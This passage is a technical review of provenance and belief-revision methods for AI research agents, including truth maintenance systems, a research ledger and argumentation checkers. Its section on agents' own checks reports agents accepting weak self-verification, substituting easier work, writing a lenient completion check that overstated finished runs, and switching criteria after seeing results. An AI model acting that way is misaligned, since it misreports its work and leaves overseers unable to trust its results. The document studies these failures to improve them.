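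Huang and colleagues stress that a language model does not meet these conditions automatically. On the IL-2 hypotheses, the error rate was 3.1% with o1 but 78% with Claude Haiku 3.5. These are old models, but the formula was the same for both, so its protection depended on the model supplying valid tests. In an analysis of POPPER's failures, the most common cause was a misinterpreted p-value (35.9%), and 17.2% involved a test that did not follow from the hypothesis.

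### The case for adversarial experiments

Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, argue that agents should spend more effort trying to disprove claims. They contrast empirical science with programming, where each run against a set of tests eliminates some faulty programs. When an agent reanalyses a fixed dataset, each new choice of sample, variables or statistical model can add another plausible explanation. Only new measurements, designed so that rival explanations predict different outcomes, reliably rule out explanations.

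In one demonstration, two agents received the same US health survey data and opposite instructions. Agent A was told to find that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and agent B was told to find no relationship. Both had to make choices that an epidemiologist could defend, and both produced the result they were assigned. A reported that symptom scores were 0.045 points lower for each additional 10 nmol/L of vitamin D (95% interval −0.068 to −0.023). B reported a change of +0.0005 points for each additional 1 nmol/L (−0.0050 to +0.0060).

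The two results conflict less than they appear to. Converted to A's units, B's estimate is +0.005, with an interval from −0.050 to +0.060. That interval includes A's estimate, so B's less precise analysis could not rule out the association that A found. The example still shows that an agent can steer an analysis towards the headline it wants, but an agent that recorded only the two headlines would wrongly conclude that the results contradict each other.

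Fa and Culjak propose that every claim an agent draws from existing data should come with the agent's best attempt to refute it. The agent would suggest alternative explanations, such as confounding or measurement error, and run checks that should fail if one of them is correct. Researchers have always known they should do this, but it took time they could spend on the next paper. Since an agent can produce a refutation attempt as easily as a supporting analysis, Fa and Culjak argue that there is little excuse for leaving it out. They regard POPPER as a step in this direction but object that it has so far only reanalysed existing databases.

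An agent told to break a claim has as much freedom as an agent told to support it. Agent B was told to break a claim, and a reader who took its result as a refutation would have been misled. The agent should therefore decide in advance which checks count and what result would make it withdraw the claim. For C, that result might be M's lead falling below one point on a version of D without duplicates. Machine learning also has an advantage here over much of biology, because the agent can often run the decisive new experiment itself.

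### When a null result refutes nothing

*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, observes that agents now calculate p-values routinely, but that no comparable machinery decides whether a test is appropriate or has enough data. VERITAS, a system for testing hypotheses about medical images, automates part of that judgment. Stoffl, Wiestler and Paetzold (2026), in *VERITAS*, assign each result one of four labels by a fixed rule:

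| Label | Condition |
|---|---|
| Supported | p < 0.05, with the effect in the predicted direction |
| Refuted | p < 0.05 with the effect in the opposite direction, or p ≥ 0.05 with power of at least 0.80 |
| Underpowered | p ≥ 0.05 with power below 0.80 |
| Invalid | The data cannot test the hypothesis, or the analysis failed |

Power is the probability that a study would detect the smallest effect the researchers consider meaningful, if that effect exists. The test of one hypothesis compared 13 brain-tumour patients who had a certain genetic change with 86 who did not. The difference was not significant, but the power was only 0.38, so a study of this size would miss an effect of that minimum size 62% of the time. A system that could only label hypotheses "supported" or "refuted" would have rejected this one on almost no evidence.

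Neither of the last two labels shows that a claim is false. If a repeat of the comparison between M and the baseline is underpowered, the agent should keep C as it stands and run more seeds. An invalid result means that the test broke down, so the agent should not count it for or against C. If the agent recorded either outcome as a refutation, it would withdraw C, and perhaps later claims that depend on it, for no good reason.

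VERITAS calculates a label from its agents' statistics and hides it from the agents, which reach their own verdict. Comparing the label with the verdict shows whether the statistics justify the agents' conclusion. On the hardest hypotheses, simpler systems that Stoffl and colleagues used for comparison gave the correct verdict up to 92% of the time but never produced statistics that led to the correct label.

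The rule is only as reliable as the numbers it receives. VERITAS had a false-refutation rate of 24.2% with small local models and 12.6% with GPT-5.2. Stoffl and colleagues attribute the higher rate to weaker code, which produced null or invalid statistics for real effects. The rule also cannot detect bias in the data, so it could label C "supported" even if P were false.

### How agents' own checks fail

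*Into the Unknown* tested agents that had to decide for themselves whether their work was sound. Ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to existing papers and specified the conditions each follow-up had to meet. Nine agents attempted all 15, and they were given the conditions and no time limit. Whenever an agent stopped, the software relaunched it to review its own work, up to five times. None of the 135 submissions met every condition, and 114 failed an integrity check.

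To find out why, Lee and colleagues inspected 64 of 105 submissions. An AI model first reviewed the logs, and three of the researchers then checked each of its judgments. They found lenient self-verification in 58 submissions, meaning the agent treated a limited check as proof of something broader or accepted a result despite evidence against it. In 34, the agent noticed it had missed a requirement but reported the shortfall instead of fixing it. In 21, it replaced the assigned work with something smaller or easier.

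Of the 64 submissions, 58 showed lenient verification. The six that didn't were all from GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced 12 of the 64. The sample had no submissions from GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, the two agents that met the largest share of the conditions, so 58 in 64 probably overstates the problem for the best current models. Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 submissions, while six of the nine agents never passed it. However, Astra was also the judge, which may have biased the results in its favour.

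Claude Fable 5 wrote a completion check that was too lenient to catch missing experiments. The model had planned to test four families of functions at two settings each, but the program that launched the experiments included them at only one setting. The check took its list of experiments from that program instead of the plan, so it reported that 41 of 41 runs were complete, although four planned runs had never started. Fable relied on this result in later reviews, so they missed the four runs too.

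A check can also become outdated as the work grows. Claude Opus 4.8 declared that a table of its model's 17 inputs was complete, then added ten more inputs, bringing the total given in the paper to 27. It later ran automatic checks for compilation errors and leftover placeholders, which all passed. It noticed the mismatch only after more than 500 further steps. The claim that the table was complete depended on the list of inputs, but nothing linked the two. If the agent had recorded that dependency, changing the list could have marked the claim as outdated.

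Agents can find a failure without acting on it. Zhang and Li saw agents flag missing evidence but keep their answers. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that its new method had missed its target and performed worse than the baseline on all three additional materials. It had already made substantial attempts to improve the method, but it then wrote the paper and checked that its experimental records were complete, which did not fix the method.

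In another case, Opus 4.8 simulated crossing laser beams in a plasma. To save computation, it used a shorter region than the original study, assuming that this would not change the relevant physics. It had declared in advance that the short simulations must match the published response to within 0.30 on its measure of error. Two of the four comparisons failed, the worst with an error of 0.81. The agent concluded that the response depends on the region's length, so its criterion had rested on a false assumption. It then compared the simulations with theoretical predictions for the shorter region instead, and three of the four points passed. The agent explained the change in its paper.

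Lee and colleagues count this as both lenient verification and insufficient backtracking. The agent disclosed the failure, and its explanation may well be correct. But the agent chose the new criterion after seeing the results, and one point still failed it. The agent could have tested its explanation by running at least one simulation at full length, or by predicting the response at a third length before simulating it.

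## Working out which conclusions fall with an assumption

When an assumption fails, an agent can easily withdraw too little or too much. *Keep Your Receipts* (2026) measured the effect of withdrawing too little in a knowledge graph, a network of facts that agents had extracted from documents and used to derive further facts and summaries. After a real retraction, deleting the facts taken directly from the retracted paper reduced the share of contaminated queries only from 32.2% to 28.0%. Most of the contamination was in derived facts and summaries, which never mentioned the paper. Deleting all of these would have removed too much, because some had a second, sound derivation.

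Language models do badly when they have to work out for themselves which conclusions to withdraw. *NAQD Env* (2026) gave three models explicit dependencies and tested whether they withdrew the right items. Across 350 scenarios and three prompts, the models made at most 6% of the required withdrawals, and only one of 3,150 attempts fully matched the reference answer. A fixed rule determines the answer in each scenario, so an ordinary program could have calculated it.

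### Labelling each belief in or out

Jon Doyle's 1979 truth maintenance system worked alongside a separate problem-solving program. The problem solver drew inferences, while Doyle's system recorded the reasons for them and determined the current set of beliefs. *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) summarises how it did this before proposing an alternative.

The system labels each statement "in" if it currently believes the statement and "out" if not. A statement that is out may still be true, since not believing a statement differs from believing it is false. A statement is in if it has at least one valid justification. Each justification has an inlist and an outlist, and it is valid when every statement on the inlist is in and every statement on the outlist is out.

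In the running example, claim C has two justifications. One has E1, E2, P and Q on its inlist, the other has E3, P and Q, and both outlists are empty. An outlist is useful for P, which the agent assumed without checking. The agent can justify P with an empty inlist and an outlist containing only O, the statement that D's training and test sets overlap. P is then in by default as long as O is out.

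Suppose a search finds duplicate pages. The labels change as follows:

1. The search result justifies O, so O comes in.
2. P's justification requires O to be out, so P goes out.
3. Both justifications for C list P, so both become invalid.
4. C goes out, along with any later conclusion that has no justification without C.

If the search program turns out to be faulty, O goes out again, and the same rules bring back P and C without any new experiment. Losing E1 invalidates the justification that lists E1 and E2, but C stays in because of E3.

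The system also has to prevent circular support. Suppose the agent concludes from C that M's design is sound, then cites the sound design as a further reason to believe C. If the agent later withdraws all three experiments, both claims still appear justified because each supports the other. Doyle's system therefore accepts a belief only if its support leads back to something that does not depend on that belief.

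If two beliefs contradict each other, the system traces their justifications back to the assumptions responsible and drops one of those assumptions. This is called dependency-directed backtracking. A simpler program would undo its most recent choice, even if that choice had nothing to do with the contradiction.

### Storing the assumptions behind each belief

Doyle's system keeps one consistent set of beliefs at a time. An agent that wants to know what would happen if P were false has to change P, let the system relabel everything, and then restore the earlier beliefs. De Kleer designed the assumption-based truth maintenance system, or ATMS, to avoid this. For each statement, it stores the smallest sets of assumptions under which the statement holds. Each set is called an environment, and a statement's environments make up its label.

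If the agent treats E1, E2, E3, P and Q as assumptions, the label of C is:

{E1, E2, P, Q} and {E3, P, Q}

C holds as long as every assumption in at least one of its environments is still in force. Withdrawing E1 leaves the environment {E3, P, Q} intact, so C still holds. Both environments include P, so C loses its support if P is withdrawn.

A computer can check this quickly by storing each set as a row of bits, one for each assumption. With the assumptions in the order E1, E2, E3, P, Q, the environment {E3, P, Q} is 00111 and {E1, E2, P, Q} is 11011. Withdrawing E1 is represented as 10000. This shares a 1 with 11011, so that environment is broken, but it shares none with 00111, so {E3, P, Q} is unaffected.

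The ATMS builds a later conclusion's label from the labels of the claims it depends on. Suppose claim F is that a team should switch to M, and that it depends on C and on S, a measurement showing that M is fast enough. The ATMS adds S to each of C's environments, which gives F the label {E1, E2, P, Q, S} and {E3, P, Q, S}. Because P is in both environments, the agent can see that F needs P, although it never linked the two directly.

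When a conclusion follows from several statements with more than one environment each, the ATMS merges one environment from each statement, in every possible combination. It then removes sets that are redundant or contradictory. In de Kleer's example, A to E are assumptions. The equation x + y = 1 holds under {A, B} or {B, C, D}, and x = 1 holds under {A, C} or {D, E}. Together, the equations imply that y = 0:

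| Environment for x + y = 1 | Environment for x = 1 | Merged set | Keep it for y = 0? |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B} | {A, C} | {A, B, C} | Yes |
| {A, B} | {D, E} | {A, B, D, E} | No, because A, B and E are known to contradict one another |
| {B, C, D} | {A, C} | {A, B, C, D} | No, because {A, B, C} is already enough |
| {B, C, D} | {D, E} | {B, C, D, E} | Yes |

A set of assumptions known to be contradictory, such as {A, B, E}, is called a nogood. Nogoods let an agent keep incompatible possibilities in the same record. If a search program reports that D's training and test sets overlap, then P conflicts with T, the assumption that the search program works. The ATMS records {P, T} as a nogood and never combines the two, but the agent can still work out what follows from each separately. Doyle's system would have to choose between them immediately.

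This flexibility can use a lot of computing resources. With n assumptions there are 2ⁿ possible environments, or 32 for the five behind C. De Kleer considers the ATMS practical even with 1,000 assumptions, because most problems involve only a tiny fraction of the possible sets. But a claim that needs ten results, each with two independent support sets, would have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 environments. Doyle's system would store 21 justifications for the same structure, two for each result and one for the claim. Doyle's system is more efficient for an agent that only needs to track which conclusions hold now, while the ATMS is better for comparing which would hold under different assumptions.

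An agent can also wait to check a conclusion until it is about to use it. The program in *Grounded Continuation* (2026) starts from the conclusion and follows its recorded dependencies backwards, accepting the conclusion only if every item it reaches still stands. It keeps track of the items it has visited, so circular dependencies don't cause an endless loop. Because every item has to stand, if either {E1, E2} or {E3} is enough to support C, the agent would need to record them as two separate arguments.

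### Choosing what to give up

Truth maintenance works out the consequences of giving up an assumption, but the agent may still have to decide which assumption to give up. If P and T conflict, for example, it has to give up one of them. The leading theory of such choices is AGM, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains that AGM adds a principle of minimal change, under which an agent should give up beliefs only when forced to, and then as few as possible. An agent that accepts that D's training and test sets overlap has to give up P, but it has no reason to doubt the accuracies it measured in E1, E2 and E3.

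Gärdenfors proposed that an agent choosing which beliefs to give up should rank them by how useful they are and give up the least useful first. A law of nature explains far more than a single observation, so the agent should normally keep the law.

The most disputed part of AGM is a rule called Recovery, under which removing a belief and then putting it back restores every belief lost in the removal. The encyclopedia gives a counterexample about someone who reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. On learning that the book is a novel, the reader stops believing that she had any children. A reliable source then reports that she did have a child. Recovery would restore the belief that she had both a son and a daughter, which the new source does not support. Similarly, an agent might withdraw C along with its original estimate of M's lead, and later learn from another laboratory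 that M does beat the baseline. It should reinstate C but not the old estimate.

AGM belief revision is hard to apply directly. Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, note that exact revision is intractable in the worst case, and that the theory gives little guidance on data structures or on where the ranking of beliefs should come from. Following recorded dependencies is easier, because the program considers only those dependencies and not every logical consequence of the agent's beliefs.

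### The liveness formula

The Transactional Research Ledger, the system Kumar and colleagues designed for research agents, combines the logic of truth maintenance with safeguards from databases. It calls an evidence record live if three conditions hold:

- Nobody has rejected or replaced the record.
- The run that produced it has not failed or become invalid.
- Every record it was derived from is also live.

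The last condition covers lineage, meaning the data a result was derived from. If E1 is an accuracy calculated from a file of predictions and that file turns out to be corrupt, E1 fails too.

For a claim c, the ledger stores the support sets S(c), the required premises R(c) and the other dependencies D(c). The liveness formula is:

Live(c) ⇔ (at least one set in S(c) has only live members) and (every item in R(c) and D(c) is live)

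For claim C, P is a required premise and Q is one of the other dependencies. Four revisions show how the formula works:

| What the agent loses | {E1, E2} | {E3} | P | Q | Is C live? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | Broken | Intact | Live | Live | Yes |
| E1 and E3 | Broken | Broken | Live | Live | No |
| P | Intact | Intact | Lost | Live | No |
| Q | Intact | Intact | Live | Lost | No |

When C stops being live, the ledger marks it stale and blocks any sentence in the manuscript that the agent has linked to C. If C is live but the ledger also holds live evidence against it, the ledger marks C "contested" without weighing the two sides.

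A claim can also lose standing without becoming stale. Each evidence record has a level: 0 if someone has only proposed it, 1 if accepted and 2 if verified. A support set is as strong as its weakest member or required premise, and the claim takes the level of its strongest live set:

level(c) = max over live support sets S of (min of the levels of the items in S and R(c))

Suppose E1, E3 and P are at level 2 and E2 is at level 1. The set {E1, E2} then gives C level 1, while {E3} gives it level 2, so C counts as verified. If the agent loses E3, C stays live but drops to level 1. "Verified" has a narrow meaning here because the ledger can check that files match their recorded fingerprints, that a run succeeded, and that a program can reproduce the reported number, but not whether the experiment was a good test of the claim.

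Kumar and colleagues point out that the list of required premises is not strictly necessary, since adding P to every support set would make C live in exactly the same cases. But listing P once is safer, because an agent that added P to {E1, E2} and forgot to add it to {E3} would keep C after P failed.

Under the draft instructions, a person decides where an item belongs by imagining that it alone proves invalid and considering what would happen to the claim. A dataset used in every experiment would be a required premise. A preprocessing script would be one of the other dependencies, because a change to it is a reason to recheck the claim but is not itself evidence. Nobody has yet tested whether two people following these instructions would classify items the same way.

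The ledger also cannot make one claim depend on another. The agent could not link F to C, so it would have to copy C's support sets, P and Q, into F's entry. The ATMS does the equivalent automatically, and copying by hand makes it easier to leave something out.

### Why separate links are not enough

A simpler ledger might link each item to the claim separately and keep the claim as long as any linked item is live. Kumar and colleagues prove that no choice of links would then represent a claim that needs both E1 and E2:

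- If the ledger links E1 to the claim, the claim stays live when E2 fails, because E1 is still live.
- If it links E2, the claim stays live when E1 fails.
- If it links neither, losing both makes no difference to the claim.

In the running example, such a ledger would handle only the loss of E1 correctly. It would wrongly keep C after losing E1 and E3, because of E2, and after losing P or Q, because the experiments were still live. If the rule instead required every linked item, C would fall with E1, even though E3 is sufficient.

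To measure the difference, Kumar and colleagues generated 300 artificial research histories and rejected evidence in each. In 815 cases, the rejection affected something downstream. The full ledger made no errors. With separate links, the ledger found only 20.5% of the claims it should have invalidated. It found none of those with joint support sets, alternative sets or required premises, and only 72.8% of those with a single item of support, because it did not follow lineage. A program that marked everything downstream of a rejected record found every affected claim, but it wrongly invalidated 30.3% of the claims that an alternative support set still justified.

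The researchers built structures into the histories that cannot be represented by separate links, and only 30% of the claims had a single item of support. A different mix would have produced a figure other than 20.5%, so these figures do not estimate how the methods would compare on real research. The full ledger's perfect score shows that the program follows its own rules correctly.

Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that those rules are not new. They wrote simple versions of Doyle's and de Kleer's systems and compared them with the ledger on 3,600 revisions, including some with deliberately damaged records. Both older methods gave the correct answer for the recorded links every time, while the ledger did so 3,551 times. In 25 of its errors, the ledger failed to report a manuscript statement that was already blocked for another reason. In the other 24, it withdrew a claim too readily because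 two conflicting links joined the same evidence to the same claim. The ledger's main addition to truth maintenance is a safer way of applying the changes.

### Committing a revision or rolling it back

A single failure can require many updates. If P fails, the ledger has to update C, the sentences that state C, and any research decision that cited P. A crash halfway through could leave a stale claim in the manuscript with nothing to mark it. The ledger therefore applies each revision as a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all:

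1. It copies the current state and notes the state's hash.
2. It applies the change to the copy, for example by rejecting P.
3. It follows the dependencies and recalculates the status of everything affected.
4. It checks the result against a fixed set of rules. For instance, every claim's stored status has to match the liveness formula, and no decision in force may cite lost evidence.
5. If every check passes and the original state still has the same hash, the copy replaces it. Otherwise, the ledger discards the copy and keeps the original.

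A language model can propose a revision but cannot override a failed check.

When several agents share a ledger, the hash helps prevent one agent's save from erasing another's. Suppose one agent rejects P while another, working from the same earlier state, adds an unrelated claim. If the second agent saves last and overwrites the file, the rejection of P is lost. In 500 simulated collisions of this kind, overwriting lost an update every time, while detecting the changed hash and retrying from the new state always kept both updates.

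Kumar and colleagues also tested the parts of this procedure separately, using 1,000 changes to a small ledger. Without checks or propagation, stale claims stayed active in 79.9% of the trials that invalidated evidence. With checks but no propagation, the ledger stayed consistent but rejected every legitimate revision, because invalidating evidence without updating the claims that use it breaks the ledger's rules. With both, it accepted all the legitimate revisions and blocked all the corrupt ones.

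In a ledger with 100,000 claims, each with its own evidence and decision, finding the claims to withdraw took about 0.2 seconds. The whole revision took 65 seconds, mostly because the program checks, copies and rewrites the entire archive for every change. The delay would be barely noticeable in a research project with a few hundred claims.

### Missing, flattened and false links

All of this depends on the links being right. To see what happens when they are not, Kumar and colleagues deliberately damaged their artificial records and measured escape, the share of invalid manuscript statements that the ledger left in place:

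| Damage to the record | Invalid statements left in place |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| 5% of true links deleted | 17.2% |
| 10% of true links deleted | 24.2% |
| 50% of true links deleted | 80.9% |
| Every joint requirement split into separate supports | 57.1% |
| 10% false support links | 23.4% |
| 30% false support links | 61.2% |

A few missing links do a lot of harm because a support set is incomplete if any of its links is missing. If each link has a 95% chance of being in the record, a set with two members has a 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, chance of being complete. If the agent never registered E2, for example, the ledger lists E1 as sufficient by itself, and the set remains when E2 fails. C has five links in all, and the chance that all five are present is 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

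A manuscript statement can depend on even more links, because it also needs a link to the claim it expresses, and the evidence may need links to the data behind it. If any link on the route is missing, the failure goes unnoticed. An escape rate of 17.2% is about what we would expect if a failure typically had to cross three or four links to reach a statement, because 0.95³·⁷ is about 0.83.

A record can also contain every link and still be wrong. If the agent registers E1 and E2 as separate supports when C needs both, the ledger keeps C after either one fails. Counting missing links would not reveal this error, so Kumar and colleagues recommend also measuring the share of claims whose support sets and premises are recorded exactly right. That share was 89% after 5% of links were deleted.

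A false support link makes the ledger count support that doesn't exist. Suppose a blog post praises M, and the agent registers the post as sufficient evidence for C. If the agent then loses E1 and E3, the blog post keeps C live. So an agent can't protect itself by registering every connection it can think of as support. A false required premise instead makes the ledger withdraw C unnecessarily. When an agent is unsure how an item bears on a claim, it is usually safer to register the item as a required premise, because a needless withdrawal leads to another check, while a false support link can hide a failure indefinitely.

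These problems do not appear in the ledger's own reports. In a separate test, Kumar and colleagues replaced some claims' true evidence with irrelevant records and then rejected the true evidence. With 20% of the true links missing, 20% of the invalid claims escaped, but the ledger showed no violations and an escape rate of zero. Measuring how well an agent registers dependencies requires comparing its record with an independent list of them.

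### Thirteen real corrections

Kumar and colleagues also tried the ledger on 13 corrections that developers had made in nine scientific software projects. One correction to TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, changed a predicted probability from 0.700 to 0.206. Another, to a statistical formula in squidpy, a package for analysing biological tissue, changed a p-value from 0.0444 to 0.0209.

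For each correction, the researchers reproduced the smallest piece of software that had changed and ran the old and new versions. They entered the old output as evidence for a claim, then replaced it with the new one. In all 13 cases, the claim then lost its support, and a check flagged the manuscript's reference to the old output as stale. The claim regained support once the researchers attached and verified the new output. The ledger's part in withdrawing support took a median of 9.6 milliseconds.

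This is better evidence than the artificial histories because the software errors were real. But regaining support means only that somebody linked the new output to the claim and that it passed the ledger's checks. Those checks could not determine whether a probability of 0.206 supports a claim that someone based on a probability of 0.700. A new result therefore does not inherit the old one's links, and somebody has to decide whether it still supports the claim.

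The researchers also wrote the claims and dependencies themselves, and a simple scripted program stood in for the research agent. The tests therefore show that the ledger can carry a real correction through existing links, but not whether an agent would have registered those links correctly. Registering them correctly is the harder part, and the results for damaged records depend on it. Kumar and colleagues plan to study this using at least 60 corrections from at least 15 projects. Two annotators would identify the true dependencies without seeing what the agents had registered.

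### Trust that weakens along links

The ledger marks each item as either live or lost, but an agent often has partial doubts. For example, it might suspect that D's training and test sets overlap but not have searched for duplicates. A graded system gives each item a trust score between 0 and 1, and a low score reduces trust in the items that depend on it.

*Plato's Cave* (Kunzler Maldaner, Valle and colleagues, 2026) describes a system like this, built to help people review papers. A language model turns a paper into a graph of up to 16 short statements, each with a role such as assumption, method, evidence or conclusion. Agents with web browsers then rate each statement on six measures, including the credibility of its sources and the rigour of its method, and the system combines the ratings into a quality score. The system also gives each link between two statements a confidence score,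 based partly on their roles and quality.

A statement's trust depends on its own quality and on the statements that lead to it, called its parents. Each parent contributes:

contribution = (parent's trust)^α × (confidence in the link)

The exponent α controls how heavily the system penalises low trust. With α = 2 and a link confidence of 0.9, a parent with a trust of 0.8 contributes about 0.58, while one with a trust of 0.4 contributes 0.14. The system combines the contributions using their minimum, their mean or one of two other rules. It also lowers its confidence in links that come from untrustworthy parents, but not below a set floor.

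Neither the minimum nor the mean can represent the structure of claim C. Suppose E1, E2, E3, P and Q each contribute 0.8, and one of them then fails completely:

| What happens | Minimum | Mean | Should C stand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.80 | 0.80 | Yes |
| E1 fails | 0 | 0.64 | Yes |
| P fails | 0 | 0.64 | No |

The minimum treats every parent as essential, so C loses all its support when E1 fails, whereas the mean treats every parent as one reason among several, so C keeps most of its support when P fails. Any rule that treats the five contributions alike will give C the same score in both cases, although C should stand if E1 fails and fall if P does.

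In the published test of graded trust, Kunzler Maldaner and colleagues scored 104 papers that people had roughly labelled good, neutral or bad. After tuning, a good paper outscored a bad one about 76% of the time, where chance would give 50%, and the rank correlation between scores and labels was about 0.40. They tuned the system on the same 104 papers, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones, and they did not compare it with any outside method. They also never invalidated a statement to see whether the right conclusions lost trust, so the test does not show how well graded trust handles a failed assumption.

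An agent can keep the support sets and still allow for partial doubt by giving each item a probability of being sound. If the items are independent, the probability that C still has everything it needs is:

(1 − (1 − e₁e₂)(1 − e₃)) × p × q

Here e₁, e₂, e₃, p and q are the probabilities for E1, E2, E3, P and Q. If all five are 0.9, the result is 0.79. Lowering e₁ to 0.5 reduces the result only to 0.77, because E3 can replace E1, but lowering p to 0.5 reduces it to 0.44. An agent with time for one check should therefore search D for duplicates before it repeats E1. However, the calculation relies on the assumption of independence. If all three experiments used the same faulty scoring program and nobody registered it, they could fail together, and the true probability would be lower than the formula gives.

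## Objections, exceptions and missing premises

Support sets show when a claim has lost its support, but a claim can also face an objection while its support is intact. Kumar and colleagues' ledger only marks such a claim "contested". To work out whether the objection succeeds or a later reply has answered it, an agent has to record each objection and reply as an argument, along with what it targets.

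### Attack and defence

*On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995) introduced the standard method for settling such disputes. An argumentation framework consists only of a set of arguments and a list of which arguments attack which. A set of arguments defends an argument if the set attacks each of that argument's attackers.

Take three arguments about claim C from the running example:

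- A: M scored higher than the baseline on D, so M is better.
- B: The agent tried fifty settings for M and only one for the baseline, so the scores do not show that M is better.
- R: B relies on an incomplete log, and the full log shows fifty settings for the baseline too.

B attacks A, and R attacks B. Let F(S) be the set of arguments that S defends. The calculation starts from the empty set and applies F until nothing changes:

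1. F(∅) = {R}. Nothing attacks R, so it needs no defence. A and B each have an attacker that the empty set does not attack.
2. F({R}) = {A, R}. R attacks B, which is A's only attacker, so R defends A.
3. F({A, R}) = {A, R}. The set no longer changes.

The result, {A, R}, is the grounded extension. The reply has reinstated A, although it adds no new evidence that M is better. Without R, the calculation would accept B and reject A. If someone later showed that the full log was a forgery and nobody answered that objection, the calculation would reject R, accept B again and reject A.

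The grounded method leaves two arguments undecided if they attack only each other. In Dung's example, one argument is that Richard Nixon was a pacifist because he was a Quaker, and the other is that he was not because he was a Republican. The empty set does not attack either argument's attacker, so F(∅) = ∅ and the method accepts neither. Dung also defines a more permissive method that returns two acceptable positions, one for each argument. The grounded method suits an agent deciding which findings to build on, because it gives a single answer and accepts nothing that remains in dispute.

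### Where an attack can land

Dung's theory does not specify what counts as an attack. Modgil and Prakken (2014), in *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation*, fill this in with a story about a man called John. Someone believes that John was in Holland Park one morning and concludes that he was in London. Undermining, rebutting and undercutting attacks each appear in the story:

- **A premise.** A witness, Jan, reports meeting John in Amsterdam that morning. This undermines the premise that John was in Holland Park.
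- **A conclusion.** The believer adds a reason for the premise, having seen John while jogging in the park. "John was in Holland Park" is now a conclusion drawn from what the believer saw, and Jan's report rebuts it.
- **An inference.** Jan turns out to be a friend of John, whom the police suspect of a robbery in the park that morning. This undercuts the step from "Jan reported it" to "it happened", because a witness with a reason to lie is an exception to the rule that witnesses usually tell the truth.

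The step from Holland Park to London is deductive, so anyone who doubts the conclusion has to find fault with an earlier step or premise.

In Dung's framework every attack has the same force, so a weak objection that nobody answers will defeat a claim with excellent evidence. Modgil and Prakken therefore let users rank arguments, so that an attack can fail if its target is stronger. But in *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences*, an undercutting attack succeeds however strong its target is. This is sensible, because even a very precise measurement can't support a conclusion it doesn't bear on.

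### How Lara reaches a verdict

Lara, the language by He and Liu, lets a research agent express these ideas in a form that software can check. A Lara program declares claims, evidence, arguments and attacks. Each claim pairs a sentence of prose with a formal version. Each piece of evidence carries a label such as "observed" or "assumed". Each argument applies a named rule of inference to the evidence, and each attack specifies the part of the argument it targets. A separate policy defines the rules of inference, their exceptions and which conclusions contradict each other. A Lara program can use the policy but cannot change it.

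The checker first confirms that every argument has what its rule requires and that the policy allows every attack. It then computes the grounded extension and gives each claim a status:

| Status | Condition |
|---|---|
| Gap | No complete argument supports the claim |
| Justified | The checker accepts at least one supporting argument |
| Contested | It accepts none, but at least one is undecided |
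| Defeated | Supporting arguments exist, but accepted arguments attack all of them |

Claim C would have two supporting arguments, one for each support set. A successful attack on P would defeat both, because the checker applies an attack on any part of an argument to every argument containing that part. "Contested" is narrower here than in the ledger, because a claim remains justified if the objection to it has been answered and is defeated if the objection succeeds against all its support.

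### A valid comparison and a defeated claim

He and Liu's main example compares a new method, which has an accuracy of 0.74, with a baseline at 0.71. The program makes two claims: that 0.71 is less than 0.74, and that the method improves accuracy on a certain distribution of data. A small certified program verifies the first. The second uses a rule for controlled experiments, which has three mandatory critical questions: whether the researchers assigned units at random, whether the sample was large enough, and whether the effect holds on other distributions. The record also contains a dead end, an experiment in which the improvement vanished when the distribution shifted.

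In the first version of the program, the author has no answer to the third question. The checker rejects any program containing an argument with an unanswered mandatory question, so the author has to leave the argument out, and the claim of improvement has a gap. The dead end has no effect yet because there is no argument for it to attack.

In the second version, the author answers the question with a result from another distribution and declares the argument. The author also declares the dead end as an undercutting attack. The policy allows this because it lists distribution shift as an exception to the rule. The attack goes unanswered, so it succeeds.

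| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Third question | Unanswered | Answered |
| Argument for improvement | None | Complete, but undercut |
| "The method improves accuracy" | Gap | Defeated |
| "0.71 is less than 0.74" | Justified | Justified |

Of the two bad verdicts, a gap requires the agent to supply what is missing, and a defeat requires it to answer an objection. He and Liu prove that adding evidence alone never changes a claim's status, because someone must also build an argument from it. They also prove that a new attack cannot move a claim into or out of a gap.

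The second verdict is open to question. The record contains one result suggesting that the improvement generalises and another in which it disappeared. A scientist would compare the two experiments, but Lara lets the exception defeat the claim because nobody attacked the exception. The claim was also only about the original distribution, so a failure elsewhere need not count against it. Requiring evidence from other distributions was a policy choice, as He and Liu acknowledge, and under a different policy the same evidence could have left the claim justified.

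Another of their programs connects the arithmetic to the claim more directly. It includes a premise that the two scores are comparable, and an audit of the experimental settings attacks that premise. The claim that the new system is better is then no longer supported, although the inequality still holds. If the two scores were equal, the checker would accept only the conclusion that the new system is at least as good.

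### Questions that every argument must answer

Mandatory questions can bring an unstated assumption into the record even if the agent never thought of it. Suppose a policy for benchmark comparisons asks whether the test set overlaps the training set. An agent could not then declare its argument for a conclusion complete without citing something for the premise that the sets don't overlap. If the policy accepts assumptions as answers, the agent could assume there is no overlap, but that assumption would then be in the record, where others can see and attack it.

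A policy can include only the questions its writer thinks of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly says that nobody can list all the exceptions to laws of nature, because they include cases that scientists have not met and may not be able to imagine. A policy can therefore protect against familiar failures, such as overlapping test data, but not against a new kind of bug.

He and Liu tried their questions on 60 claims from research records, some converted from papers and some written by agents. They found gaps in 48 claims, judged nine justified and judged three defeated. Of 176 mandatory questions, 71 had no satisfactory answer. A machine annotated the records and humans have not yet reviewed them, so the 48 gaps show what was missing from the encoded versions and don't establish that four in five claims lacked support.

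The records contained few objections, with only three valid attacks across the 60 claims. Of the 194 recorded dead ends that the study classified, only four were candidates for an attack, and the rest were alternatives that the researchers had rejected. A verdict of "justified" may therefore reflect the lack of recorded objections more than the strength of the claim.

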